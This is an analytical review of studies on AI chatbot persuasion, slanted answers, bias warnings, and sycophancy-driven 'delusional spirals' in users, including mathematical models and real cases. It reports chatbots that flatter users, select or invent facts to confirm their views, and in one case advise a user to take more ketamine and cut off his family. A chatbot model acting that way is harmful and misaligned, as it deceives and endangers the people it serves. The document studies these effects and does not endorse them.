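Much of the research on the second link follows *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which found that people believed conspiracy theories less after discussing them with an LLM. Later work cited in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that LLMs can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

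Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that these conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs even when people thought they were talking to a human expert. Waldron takes this as a sign that the arguments persuaded people, rather than any belief in the AI's authority. But a human expert is an authority too, so the result shows only that the effect doesn't depend on people knowing they are talking to an AI.

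Before the 2024 American presidential election, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 people exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, 2025). The participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). In conversations about policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Waldron reports that the shift towards Harris was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in earlier elections.

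In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) also reports a double-digit effect in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most Americans had probably settled their view of Trump years earlier, which may be why chatbots moved voters less on the presidential candidates.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. In them, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 LLMs, which was instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across conditions, agreement with the position was 9.4 points higher afterward, on a 100-point scale, than among people who had no such conversation. Among people who had disagreed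 with the position beforehand, the difference was 15.2 points.

Talking with a model was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from the same model in one comparison and 52% more in another. These figures imply that reading the message moved people by about 7 points, so most of the effect doesn't require a conversation.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what makes a model more persuasive and how each change affects its accuracy.

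| Change | Added persuasion, in points | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 | Fell by about 13 points |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (small and large Llama models) | 2.3 | Fell by 2 points |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 | Fell in the most persuasive models, for example from 78% to 62% in the newer GPT-4o |
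| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 | Rose with size when models had the same later training |

Giving the model information about the user added only 0.4 points. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as appealing to the user's moral values, worked worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive.

Most changes that made models more persuasive also made them produce more checkable claims. The researchers estimated that a model combining every persuasive feature would move people by 15.9 points. In these conditions the models made about 22 claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of about 6 claims and 16% inaccurate. The errors seem to be a by-product of producing so many claims. Telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a mild test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate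 claims by only 2.5 points.

In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared LLMs with human persuaders, without telling the people being persuaded which they were talking to. LLMs moved people by about 13 to 14 points, compared with 4.7 for randomly chosen online workers, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. After two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, debaters reached 9.7 points.

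The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Its average reply shrank from 294 words to 55, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. This supports the idea that the amount of information matters, but the limit also cut everything else in the replies, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the claims.

People seemed unable to tell which claims were false. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. So even users persuaded by the arguments depend on the source for the facts in them. A long list of facts may also make people overconfident in a model's answers, as long explanations did.

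### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect in Lin and colleagues' American experiment remained after a month.

In the longest follow-up, part of the 2026 experiments, 2,782 participants rated the same issues again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The LLMs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

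If an effect shrank to 40% of its size every month, about 1% would remain after five months. The follow-up found that about 15% remained, which suggests that people lose most of the shift early and keep a small part for much longer. This comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different models and the estimate of 1.9 points is uncertain.

Changes in behaviour may not last even that long. In another of the 2026 experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, those who had talked to an LLM gave 21 pence more, and those who had talked to canvassers from a fundraising firm gave 7 pence more. When the participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues could not detect an effect of either kind of conversation.

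### Answers that lean without being asked to persuade

In all these experiments, the model had instructions to persuade. In ordinary use, a slanted answer is more likely to come in reply to a plain question. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested something closer to this with 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. The researchers gave each person a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without telling them it might be slanted. Participants used it to learn about little-known topics, such as covenant marriage, and to decide how a city should divide its money.

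When asking about the topics, people mostly treated the model like a search engine, and 81% of their opening questions asked what the topic was. The biased models generally moved their opinions further than the neutral one did, unless people already agreed. But on topics that liberals tend to favour, the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral one also moved people in that direction.

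People used the model as an oracle more often in the budget task, where 48% asked for its opinion. After talking to the conservative model, Democrats cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. After talking to the liberal model, Republicans raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut the share for public safety by 6.6.

Just over half of the people who used a biased model recognised that it was biased, and the bias influenced them about as much as it influenced those who did not. But the researchers did not control who noticed the bias, and the sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

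*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) also tested GPT-4o without political instructions. In the study, 1,912 Americans read about a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968, then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. Some read Wikipedia's summaries. Others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o, instructed to write either as a historian and teacher or from a liberal or conservative point of view.

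On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), average opinion was 3.47 after the Wikipedia summaries and 3.57 after GPT-4o's ordinary ones. The liberal summaries raised it to 3.67, and the conservative ones lowered it to 3.36. On a 100-point scale, the differences from Wikipedia would be about 2.5 points for the ordinary summaries, 5 for the liberal ones and 3 for the conservative ones.

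The result for the ordinary summaries is the closest to everyday use, but also the least certain. It was significant for the whole sample but not for liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. The comparison also can't separate a slant in GPT-4o from a slant in Wikipedia. If 2.5 points is typical, an ordinary slanted answer has about a quarter of the effect of the average conversation in the 2025 persuasion experiments. Readers have little reason to resist a slant like this, since a fact-checker would find nothing wrong with the summaries.

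### Looking things up with a chatbot

People also learn true things from chatbots. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), 1,147 British residents rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Each person then researched two of these topics with either an LLM or a search engine and rated the statements again.

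Researching the statements made people believe the true ones more and the false ones less, almost equally so whether they used an LLM or a search engine. It widened the gap in belief between true and false statements by 0.26 on the researchers' scale, and the choice of tool changed this by only 0.02. People who used an LLM finished slightly faster, in 17.9 minutes on average compared with 19.8 for those who used a search engine.

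Doing research with either tool also moved people's opinions in a progressive direction, by similar amounts. A change of opinion after using a chatbot therefore does not by itself show that the chatbot was slanted, since people may change their minds because they have learned something.

In another experiment, with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o either to be persuasive or to support the user's existing beliefs. Neither version changed belief in true and false statements differently from ordinary GPT-4o. The persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, so if it talked some people into a false statement and others out of it, the two effects could cancel out in the average. That could explain why the result seems to contradict the persuasion experiments. Comparing people by which side the model took would test this.

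The result for the ordinary models is more convincing. In 2024, using them to look up well-covered political topics left people about as well informed as searching the web. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if someone slanted the models or the pages they retrieved.

### Does it help to know that a model is biased?

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested whether a warning weakens a chatbot's influence. In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans talked to GPT-4.1 about an economic belief they held that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The researchers told the model to persuade participants of the economists' view without making anything up.

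Beforehand, a quarter of the participants saw only a waiting screen, and another quarter read a general warning that AI systems may be biased. The third group read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. The fourth group read a similar warning with facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the other party. Republicans learned that he had once compared Trump to Hitler, and Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

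Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the shorter partisan warning and by 0.86 after the longer one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. Persuasion was also significantly lower after either partisan warning than after the general one. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34% completely reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22% after the longer partisan warning.

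These percentages may understate how well the warnings worked. Everyone had a conversation, so we don't know how much people's answers would have changed just from answering the same question twice. If agreement would have fallen by 0.30 without a conversation, the model's own effect was 0.90, and the longer warning removed 38% of it, so most of the effect still remained.

The warnings also reduced the influence of a model that argued for the expert consensus, so the people who received them ended up less accurate, judged against that consensus. Warning people about bias can therefore stop them from learning from a sound model as well as protect them from a slanted one.

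The warnings in the co-writing experiments had no detectable effect, and several differences in design could explain this:

- **What people did:** In a chat, people can argue with the model, and those who had read the longer partisan warning wrote more and argued more. Someone who is writing an essay with suggestions has nobody to argue with and may come to see the suggested argument as her own.
- **What the warning said:** DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that the model favoured their political opponents, which may give them a stronger reason to resist than the news that an assistant is biased.
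- **What people believed before:** Everyone in the chat experiment already held the view that the model attacked, so they had a position to defend. People who wrote with an assistant may have had no firm view, or may have partly agreed with it.
- **How easy a reduction was to detect:** The co-writing experiment with warnings had about half as many people, and probably a smaller shift to reduce. If the assistant moved opinions by half a point on a five-point scale, a 28% reduction would be only 0.14 points.

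Because of the last difference, the co-writing experiment could have missed a reduction of this size, so the two results may not conflict. Researchers could tell the other explanations apart by giving people the same warning before a chat and before a writing task.

### From one answer to a whole population

To estimate how far a slant would move a whole population, we can multiply three numbers:

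change in average belief = share of people who ask × increase in how often they get a slanted answer × effect of each slanted answer

Suppose 20% of people ask a chatbot about a topic. Someone floods the web with slanted pages, which raises the share of answers that repeat the slanted claim by 18 percentage points, from 16% to 34%, as in the earlier example of retrieved pages. If each slanted answer moves belief by 10 points on a 100-point scale, the population's average belief moves by 0.20 × 0.18 × 10 = 0.36 points. All of that change comes from the 3.6% of people who get a slanted answer because of the added pages, and each of them moves by 10 points.

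| Quantity | Value used | Has anyone measured it? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who ask | 20% | Only for politics in general. Luettgau and colleagues estimate that up to 13% of eligible British voters asked a chatbot about politics before the 2024 election. |
| Increase in slanted answers | 18 points | Not in ordinary use. Experiments show that retrieved pages change answers, but not how often this happens to users. |
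| Effect of each slanted answer | 10 points | Yes, for paid participants who talked to a model that was trying to persuade them. Ordinary summaries moved readers by about 2.5 points. |

The 20% is probably too high for any single topic, since the 13% covers every political question people asked. With an effect of 2.5 points instead of 10, the change in average belief would be 0.09 points. Vargiu and Nai also point out that in real politics, many opposing messages compete for attention, and some could undo the effect of a slanted answer.

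The effect would also fade. If people got one slanted answer and kept 15% of the shift after several months, the 0.36 points would shrink to about 0.05. Repetition could prevent this. Suppose people ask about the topic every month, each slanted answer moves their belief another 10 points, and 40% of any earlier shift remains by the next month. Someone who gets a slanted answer every time would have moved 10 points after the first, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, and the total would level off at 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 16.7 points. The change in average belief would level off at 0.6 points instead of 0.36.

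Repeated answers might add less than this, because the arguments would no longer be new or because users would start to notice the slant. Repetition might then only restore the original shift as it fades. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research, so we don't yet know which assumption is more accurate.

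## Can a chatbot mislead a user who reasons perfectly?

In the persuasion experiments, the researchers told the model which side to take. A sycophantic chatbot instead supports whatever the user has just said. Over a long conversation, this might leave her certain of something false, if agreement makes her more confident and her more confident messages then draw more agreement. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether this can happen to someone who weighs evidence without error.

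### One round of conversation

An ideal reasoner changes her beliefs by Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)

In the model, the claim is a yes-or-no matter such as whether vaccines are safe, and it is in fact true. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so in 70% of rounds and voices doubt in the rest.
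2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts, each of which counts for or against the claim.
3. With a probability called the sycophancy rate, it gives whichever reply will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to invent a fact. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot always picks at random and tells the truth.

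A fact supports the claim with probability 3/5 if the claim is true and 2/5 if it is false. Each supporting fact multiplies the user's odds by 1.5, and each contrary fact divides them by 1.5. If she starts at even odds, a lead of 11 facts for either side makes her 98.9% sure of that side, and a lead of 12 makes her more than 99% sure. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic delusional spiral if she becomes more than 99% sure of a falsehood within 100 rounds.

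### How true facts can mislead

A chatbot that never invents facts can still choose which ones to report. Suppose the user expresses doubt about the true claim. An impartial chatbot gives her a fact that supports her doubt 40% of the time. A sycophantic one can do so whenever at least one of its two facts supports the doubt, which happens in 1 − (3/5)² = 64% of rounds. If she expresses the true view instead, it can give her a supporting fact in 1 − (2/5)² = 84% of rounds.

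The paper's settings also imply a tipping point. Let p be the user's belief in the true claim, and suppose the chatbot is truthful but always sycophantic. The chance that its next reply supports the truth is

0.84p + 0.36(1 − p) = 0.36 + 0.48p

At p = 0.5 this is 60%, the same as with an impartial chatbot. But it falls below 50% when p is less than 0.14/0.48, or about 29%, and she then drifts towards error on average. Three more contrary facts than supporting ones are enough to lower p from 50% to 23%. With no limit on the number of rounds, about 15% of unsuspecting users would eventually become 99% sure of the falsehood, compared with 0.8% of those who talk to an impartial chatbot.

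The same calculation gives the tipping point for other sycophancy rates. The table shows how low the user's belief in the truth must fall at each rate before she drifts towards error.

| Sycophancy rate | Truthful chatbot | Chatbot that invents facts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Never | 27% |
| 50% | 8% | 40% |
| 70% | 20% | 46% |
| 100% | 29% | 50% |

In the cases marked "never" in the table, a user can still become certain of the falsehood through a run of bad luck, and sycophancy makes such runs more likely.

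It is unclear which row describes real chatbots. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate by Fanous and colleagues (2025) that leading models are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time. However, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that the models Fanous and colleagues tested changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. That study also measured whether models change an answer after an objection, which is different from choosing which facts to mention.

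The tipping point also depends on how the user talks. A user who always voiced the view she found more likely would drift towards error as soon as her belief in the truth fell below 50%. If she asked neutral questions instead, the chatbot would have no opinion to affirm.

### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 sycophancy rates from 0 to 100%. When the chatbot could invent facts and the user suspected nothing, the share of catastrophic spirals rose from almost zero with an impartial chatbot to half with one that was always sycophantic. What an always-sycophantic chatbot says doesn't depend on the truth, so the user is as likely to become certain of the falsehood as of the truth. With the paper's settings, she ends up certain of the first opinion she voices about 74% of the time. Chandra and colleagues say that this first opinion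 determines which view she becomes certain of, but it doesn't fully determine it, because she may voice the other view in the next round.

For comparison, they simulated a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of what the user had said. It also caused some spirals, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every rate above zero. So falsehoods cause more spirals when they are chosen to agree with the user's opinion. Restricting the sycophantic chatbot to true facts made spirals less common, but even at a sycophancy rate of 10% they were significantly more frequent than with an impartial chatbot.

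Chandra and colleagues then gave the user a correct picture of how the chatbot chooses its replies. This informed user doesn't know the sycophancy rate, so she first treats all rates as equally likely, then estimates the rate and the truth of the claim together. Spirals became far rarer. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the chart's scale runs to 1.5% for informed users and 60% for unsuspecting ones.

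When the chatbot could invent facts, informed users did worst at moderate sycophancy rates. Spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot at rates from 10% to 50%, and became less common at 60% and above. To mislead an informed user, a chatbot has to be sycophantic enough to distort the evidence but not so sycophantic that she stops believing it. If her belief is at 50%, an impartial chatbot agrees with her half the time, while one that always flatters and invents agrees every time. After it has agreed ten times in a row, she has good reason to ignore it. She then learns little about vaccines, but her belief stays near 50% and she doesn't become deluded.

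With a truthful chatbot, the informed user's risk kept rising with the sycophancy rate. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective truth is harder to detect than invention, and their settings support this. When her belief is at 50%, a truthful chatbot that flatters her whenever possible agrees with her 74% of the time, about as often as one that invents facts but flatters her in only half of its replies.

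### What the informed user does differently

A user who knows that a chatbot is truthful but always sycophantic should give more weight to its disagreement than to its agreement. If she voices doubt and it agrees, she should divide her odds by only 1.31 (0.84/0.64), since it would probably have had a fact to support her whether or not her doubt was right. If it contradicts her, neither of its facts supported her, and she should multiply her odds by 2.25 (0.36/0.16). An unsuspecting user would use a factor of 1.5 in both cases.

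Bayes' rule also limits how often a user with a correct picture of the chatbot can go badly wrong, though this limit doesn't apply to the unsuspecting user. If a claim is true, her odds against it stay the same on average from one reply to the next. If they start at 1 to 1, they can therefore reach 99 to 1 in at most one conversation in 99, or about 1%. When she doesn't know the sycophancy rate, the limit applies to the average over all the rates she considers possible, so she can exceed it with some chatbots only if she stays below it with others.

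This makes the paper's title somewhat misleading. In the worst case, half of unsuspecting users go wrong because they reason perfectly from the false assumption that the chatbot's replies are a fair sample of the facts. Among users who understand the chatbot, catastrophic error is about as rare as 99% confidence implies. Chandra and colleagues rightly argue that even a slight increase matters when a billion people use chatbots, but an impartial chatbot would also leave some of those people confidently wrong.

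They compare the informed user with the judge in an example from "Bayesian persuasion", a theory that the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow published in 2011. A judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. Without an investigation she convicts nobody, and after a perfect one she convicts 30%. But the prosecutor designs the investigation, and he must report its result honestly. He chooses one that incriminates all of the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent, so out of 100 defendants it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge knows how the investigation was designed, correctly concludes that an incriminated defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, and convicts all 60.

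The prosecutor gets more convictions without giving the judge any mistaken probabilities. He can do this because she convicts when she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. If she required 99%, he could raise convictions from 30% only to 30.3% (0.30/0.99). The example shows that a strategy can work even on someone who knows about it, but it gives little reason to expect that a user who reasons perfectly would become nearly certain of something false. The comparison with chatbots fits better when users act on modest probabilities. A user who would cancel a vaccination if she thought it 50% likely to be dangerous is much easier to influence than one who would need to be 99% sure.

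### A test with people

Batista and Griffiths reached a similar result independently. In their model, the chatbot produces examples as if the user's guess were true, and she takes them for a fair sample of the world. They prove that each user becomes more and more certain, although the examples add no information, and that the average belief across many users does not change. If everyone starts out 70% sure of the truth, about 70% end up certain of it and 30% end up certain of the falsehood.

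They tested this on 557 people with a puzzle about finding the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. An assistant built on GPT-5.1 then chose the next sequence. If someone guessed "increases by 2", an assistant told to confirm the guess might offer 8, 10, 12, and one told to disconfirm it might offer 2, 8, 14. Both sequences fit the true rule, so neither assistant had to lie.

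| How the assistant chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To disconfirm the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

People using the ordinary assistant did about as badly at finding the rule as people using the one told to confirm their guesses. This fits the theory, and so does the success of people shown random sequences, which their guesses could not influence. More people in the random-sequence group failed to give a final confidence rating (16%, compared with 2% in the confirming group), but even if all those people had missed the rule, about 25% of the random-sequence group would have found it.

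The disconfirming assistant's users found the rule more often than the confirming assistant's users, 14.1% against 8.4%, but the difference could be due to chance. Random even numbers may have worked better because evenness is the only pattern they show. Another group used an assistant that was instructed to praise their thinking but not told which sequences to choose. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, twice the share with the ordinary assistant. The choice of examples therefore seems to have mattered more than flattery in this task.

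Every participant had an assistant, so the experiment does not show whether the ordinary assistant was worse than none. Three rounds of a number puzzle, which took about five minutes, are also weak evidence about beliefs people care about.

### How much weight a chatbot's word carries

In these models, every reply carries a fixed weight. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with the dials of belief*, argue that the weight itself depends on how a company sets up its chatbot. They treat the chatbot's statements as testimony, and use "precision" for how much a person relies on a belief or a piece of testimony. They describe the balance between the two in words. The standard formula for it is a weighted average:

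new belief = (prior precision × prior belief + testimony precision × testimony) / (prior precision + testimony precision)

Suppose a user rates the promise of her own physics theory at 20 out of 100, and a chatbot's reply implies a rating of 80. If her prior belief has a precision of 3 and the testimony has a precision of 1, she moves to 35, for a weight of advice of 0.25. If she thinks the chatbot is three times as reliable, the same reply moves her to 50, for a weight of 0.5.

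Morrin and colleagues list settings that might raise the testimony's precision. A chatbot with a long memory can return to themes from earlier conversations, so that an odd idea begins to seem plausible because it keeps coming up. A warm and consistent persona may feel like a dependable adviser, while one that hedges and sometimes disagrees may keep users from becoming convinced as quickly. A natural voice and quick replies could keep people talking longer and leave them less time to check other sources.

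Suppose the chatbot repeats its view ten times, with a precision of 1 each time, and the user treats each reply as independent evidence, although all ten come from one source. By the same formula, her belief moves to (3 × 20 + 10 × 80) / 13, or about 66. Its precision also rises from 3 to 13, which makes it much harder to move back. Her mistake resembles that of Chandra and colleagues' unsuspecting user.

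Morrin and colleagues propose testing the account's predictions by assigning settings at random. They expect deeper memory and certain personas to speed up conviction, and well-judged disagreement to make people more willing to revise their beliefs. They also expect stronger effects in people with raised dopamine activity, for instance because of medication. The little existing evidence is mixed. Warmth made people somewhat more willing to accept wrong answers in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, but in Akbulut and colleagues' five-day study, people did not accept more impossible suggestions from a model with a memory than from one without.

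Some of the predictions would be hard to refute. Morrin and colleagues suggest that predictable replies may strengthen a belief because they feel dependable, and varied replies may strengthen it because they feel like revelations. Either result would fit the formula, because it doesn't specify how much precision a given setting adds. Researchers would have to measure that separately before they could use the formula to predict anyone's belief.

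### Adding feedback, decay and other people

Later models drop some of Chandra and colleagues' assumptions. *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) describes a model by Gallacher (2026) in which the chatbot becomes more sycophantic when the user is satisfied, which speeds up the spiral.

In an earlier paper, *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), Ghosh and colleagues add a natural tendency for beliefs to return to a resting point. They describe the user's belief by H, the logarithm of her odds in favour of the delusion, so that H = 0 means she is undecided. When she has no prior leaning, H changes at the rate

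dH/dt = aH − r(e^H − e^−H)

The first term is the feedback, whose strength, a, is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by her liking for flattery. The second term pulls her back towards indecision, with a strength set by r. If a is less than 2r, any conviction fades. If a is greater than 2r, indecision becomes unstable, and the smallest leaning grows until she settles into one of two fixed beliefs, one true and one false. Strong enough outside evidence can remove the false fixed belief, after which her belief moves back to the truth.

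Under the equation, beliefs beyond this threshold are less firm than Ghosh and colleagues suggest when they call them unshakeable. With feedback 50% above the threshold, the user settles at about 83% confidence in the delusion. Holding her at 99% would take feedback nearly 11 times the threshold. No one has measured a or r in people, so we don't know which side of the threshold ordinary users are on.

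Most of these models also give the user no source of information besides the chatbot. Suppose we extend Chandra and colleagues' model so that the unsuspecting user reads one randomly chosen true fact elsewhere for every reply from the truthful, always sycophantic chatbot. Her tipping point then falls from 29% to about 8%. With two such facts per reply, she drifts towards the truth whatever she currently believes. These results are probably optimistic, because people often word their web searches to match what they already think, so the facts they find are not a random sample either.

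*Teacher Knows It Best*, by Ghosh and colleagues, models a network in which each user is influenced by both her chatbot and her neighbours. A few well-connected "teachers" move steadily towards the truth and can bring the whole network out of a shared delusion. Under a fixed budget, the paper recommends a few teachers who learn fast over many who learn slowly, at least when the teachers start out sufficiently deluded. This advice depends heavily on the assumption that a teacher's influence grows without limit as she becomes more certain, so that a single extremely certain teacher can outweigh everyone else. In reality, people may stop listening to someone whose views are so far from their own.

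### What reported delusions can show

Chandra and colleagues describe one of the cases that prompted this research. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project, a support group, has documented almost 300 cases of people who became dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots.

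Torres and Allan Brooks, who wrongly believed he had made a great mathematical discovery, both eventually suspected that their chatbots were flattering them, but they kept spiralling. Chandra and colleagues take this as a sign that awareness of flattery is not enough to stop a spiral. But the informed user in their model would have become sceptical of a chatbot that agreed with almost everything, so the two cases may be better evidence of how real people differ from ideal reasoners than of the limits of ideal reasoning.

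*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. The study had no comparison group, so these figures can't show that sycophancy caused the harm. Ordinary conversations with the same chatbots might contain nearly as much sycophancy.

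Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used chat logs from 19 people, including members of the same support group, to estimate how much the user and the chatbot influenced each other. An LLM marked whether each message endorsed a delusion. The researchers then fitted a model in which each endorsement raises the odds of later ones, both by the same speaker and by the other, and this effect fades over time.

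| Influence | Average increase in the odds of endorsing a delusion | Time for half the effect of one message to fade |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 3.0 times | 2.5 turns |
| User on her own later messages | 1.5 times | 2.4 turns |
| Chatbot on user | 1.5 times | 0.8 turns |
| User on chatbot | 1.3 times | 0.5 turns |

Mehta and colleagues found that a single message from the user affected the chatbot strongly but briefly, and that the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies did most to keep delusions going. None of the models above represents this consistency. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the chatbot responds only to the opinion the user has just expressed, so it would drop a delusion as soon as the user did. If Mehta and colleagues are right, a real chatbot may bring the delusion up again after the user has begun to doubt it, so developers should test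 whether a chatbot can recover from its own bad replies.

The model fitted the logs much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user. This is evidence of a loop, but it rests on timing, which something other than influence could also explain. For example, if a conversation turns to a user's theory of the universe, both speakers will endorse it more often for a while even if neither influences the other. The LLM that labelled each message also read the three before it, so a delusional exchange may have made the next message look delusional too, which would exaggerate the links. Mehta and colleagues say that their results do not establish causation, and that an experiment to induce delusions would be unethical.

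Clinicians face the same uncertainty with individual patients. Morrin and colleagues report that heavier chatbot use often seems to come before stronger conviction, but someone who is already becoming ill may turn to a chatbot for reassurance. Many of the patients had other risk factors, such as lack of sleep, isolation, stimulant use or earlier signs of psychosis. Some, but not all, became less convinced after they stopped using the chatbot. Morrin and colleagues therefore think that in most cases AI triggers, prolongs or shapes a delusion but is not its only cause. No population studies show how common such delusions are, or whether they are more common among chatbot users than among similar people who don't use chatbots.

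In 2025, a routine update accidentally made GPT-4o much more sycophantic for a time, as OpenAI acknowledged. The company could provide better evidence by comparing users' conversations before, during and after the change, which would separate the effect of sycophancy from that of chatbot use in general. As far as Morrin and colleagues know, OpenAI has not released any data on how the change affected users.

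## What happens when a whole population learns from the same AI?

Models of a single user and her chatbot leave out the possibility that the chatbot's next version will learn from her. Developers train new versions partly on what people write and how they rate answers, and a popular chatbot will already have influenced some of that material. Several recent models therefore describe a whole population that shares one AI. They identify different dangers and sometimes imply opposite advice.

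### Counting the same evidence twice

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) worry about lock-in, a state in which a group's shared belief no longer responds to new evidence. Their model has N agents (one AI and N − 1 users) who all estimate the same unknown number. In every round, each agent makes a new observation, which is right on average but contains random error.

Each agent keeps a private average of its own observations. It also forms a combined belief by adding the beliefs it receives from others to this average, weighting each source by its precision, which here means how confident the source is. The AI receives every user's combined belief and each user receives the AI's, but users don't communicate with one another.

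A trust matrix records how much of another agent's stated precision each agent accepts. A value of 0 means that it ignores the other agent, 0.5 means that it halves the stated precision, and 1 means that it takes it at face value. The AI trusts each user to the degree λ1, and each user trusts the AI to the degree λ2. With two users, the matrix looks like this, where each row shows whom that agent trusts:

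| | AI | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0 | λ1 | λ1 |
| User A | λ2 | 0 | 0 |
| User B | λ2 | 0 | 0 |

The users' one mistake is to treat the AI's belief as independent evidence, although it already includes what they told it. A user therefore counts her own observations again when she hears them back from the AI, then reports her updated belief to the AI as if it were new evidence.

Whether this does lasting damage depends on how much of an observation survives each trip through the AI. Suppose there are 100 users and both trust levels are 0.1. One user makes an observation with a precision of 1, and the AI accepts a tenth of it. The AI passes this on to 100 users, who each accept a tenth of what they hear, or 0.01. Added up over all the users, the echo has a precision of 100 × 0.01 = 1, as much as the original observation. In general, each trip multiplies the weight of an observation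 by

(N − 1) · λ1 · λ2

The echoes grow if each trip multiplies their weight by more than 1, and fade if the multiplier is below 1. If both trust levels are 0.11, the multiplier is 1.21, and after 50 trips the echo of a single observation has nearly 14,000 times its original weight.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if this product is at most 1, every agent's combined belief converges to the truth with probability 1. If the product is greater than 1, the combined belief converges to the truth with probability 0. The theorem as printed uses the symbol for the private average, but the proof is about the combined belief. The private average always converges to the truth, because the random errors cancel out.

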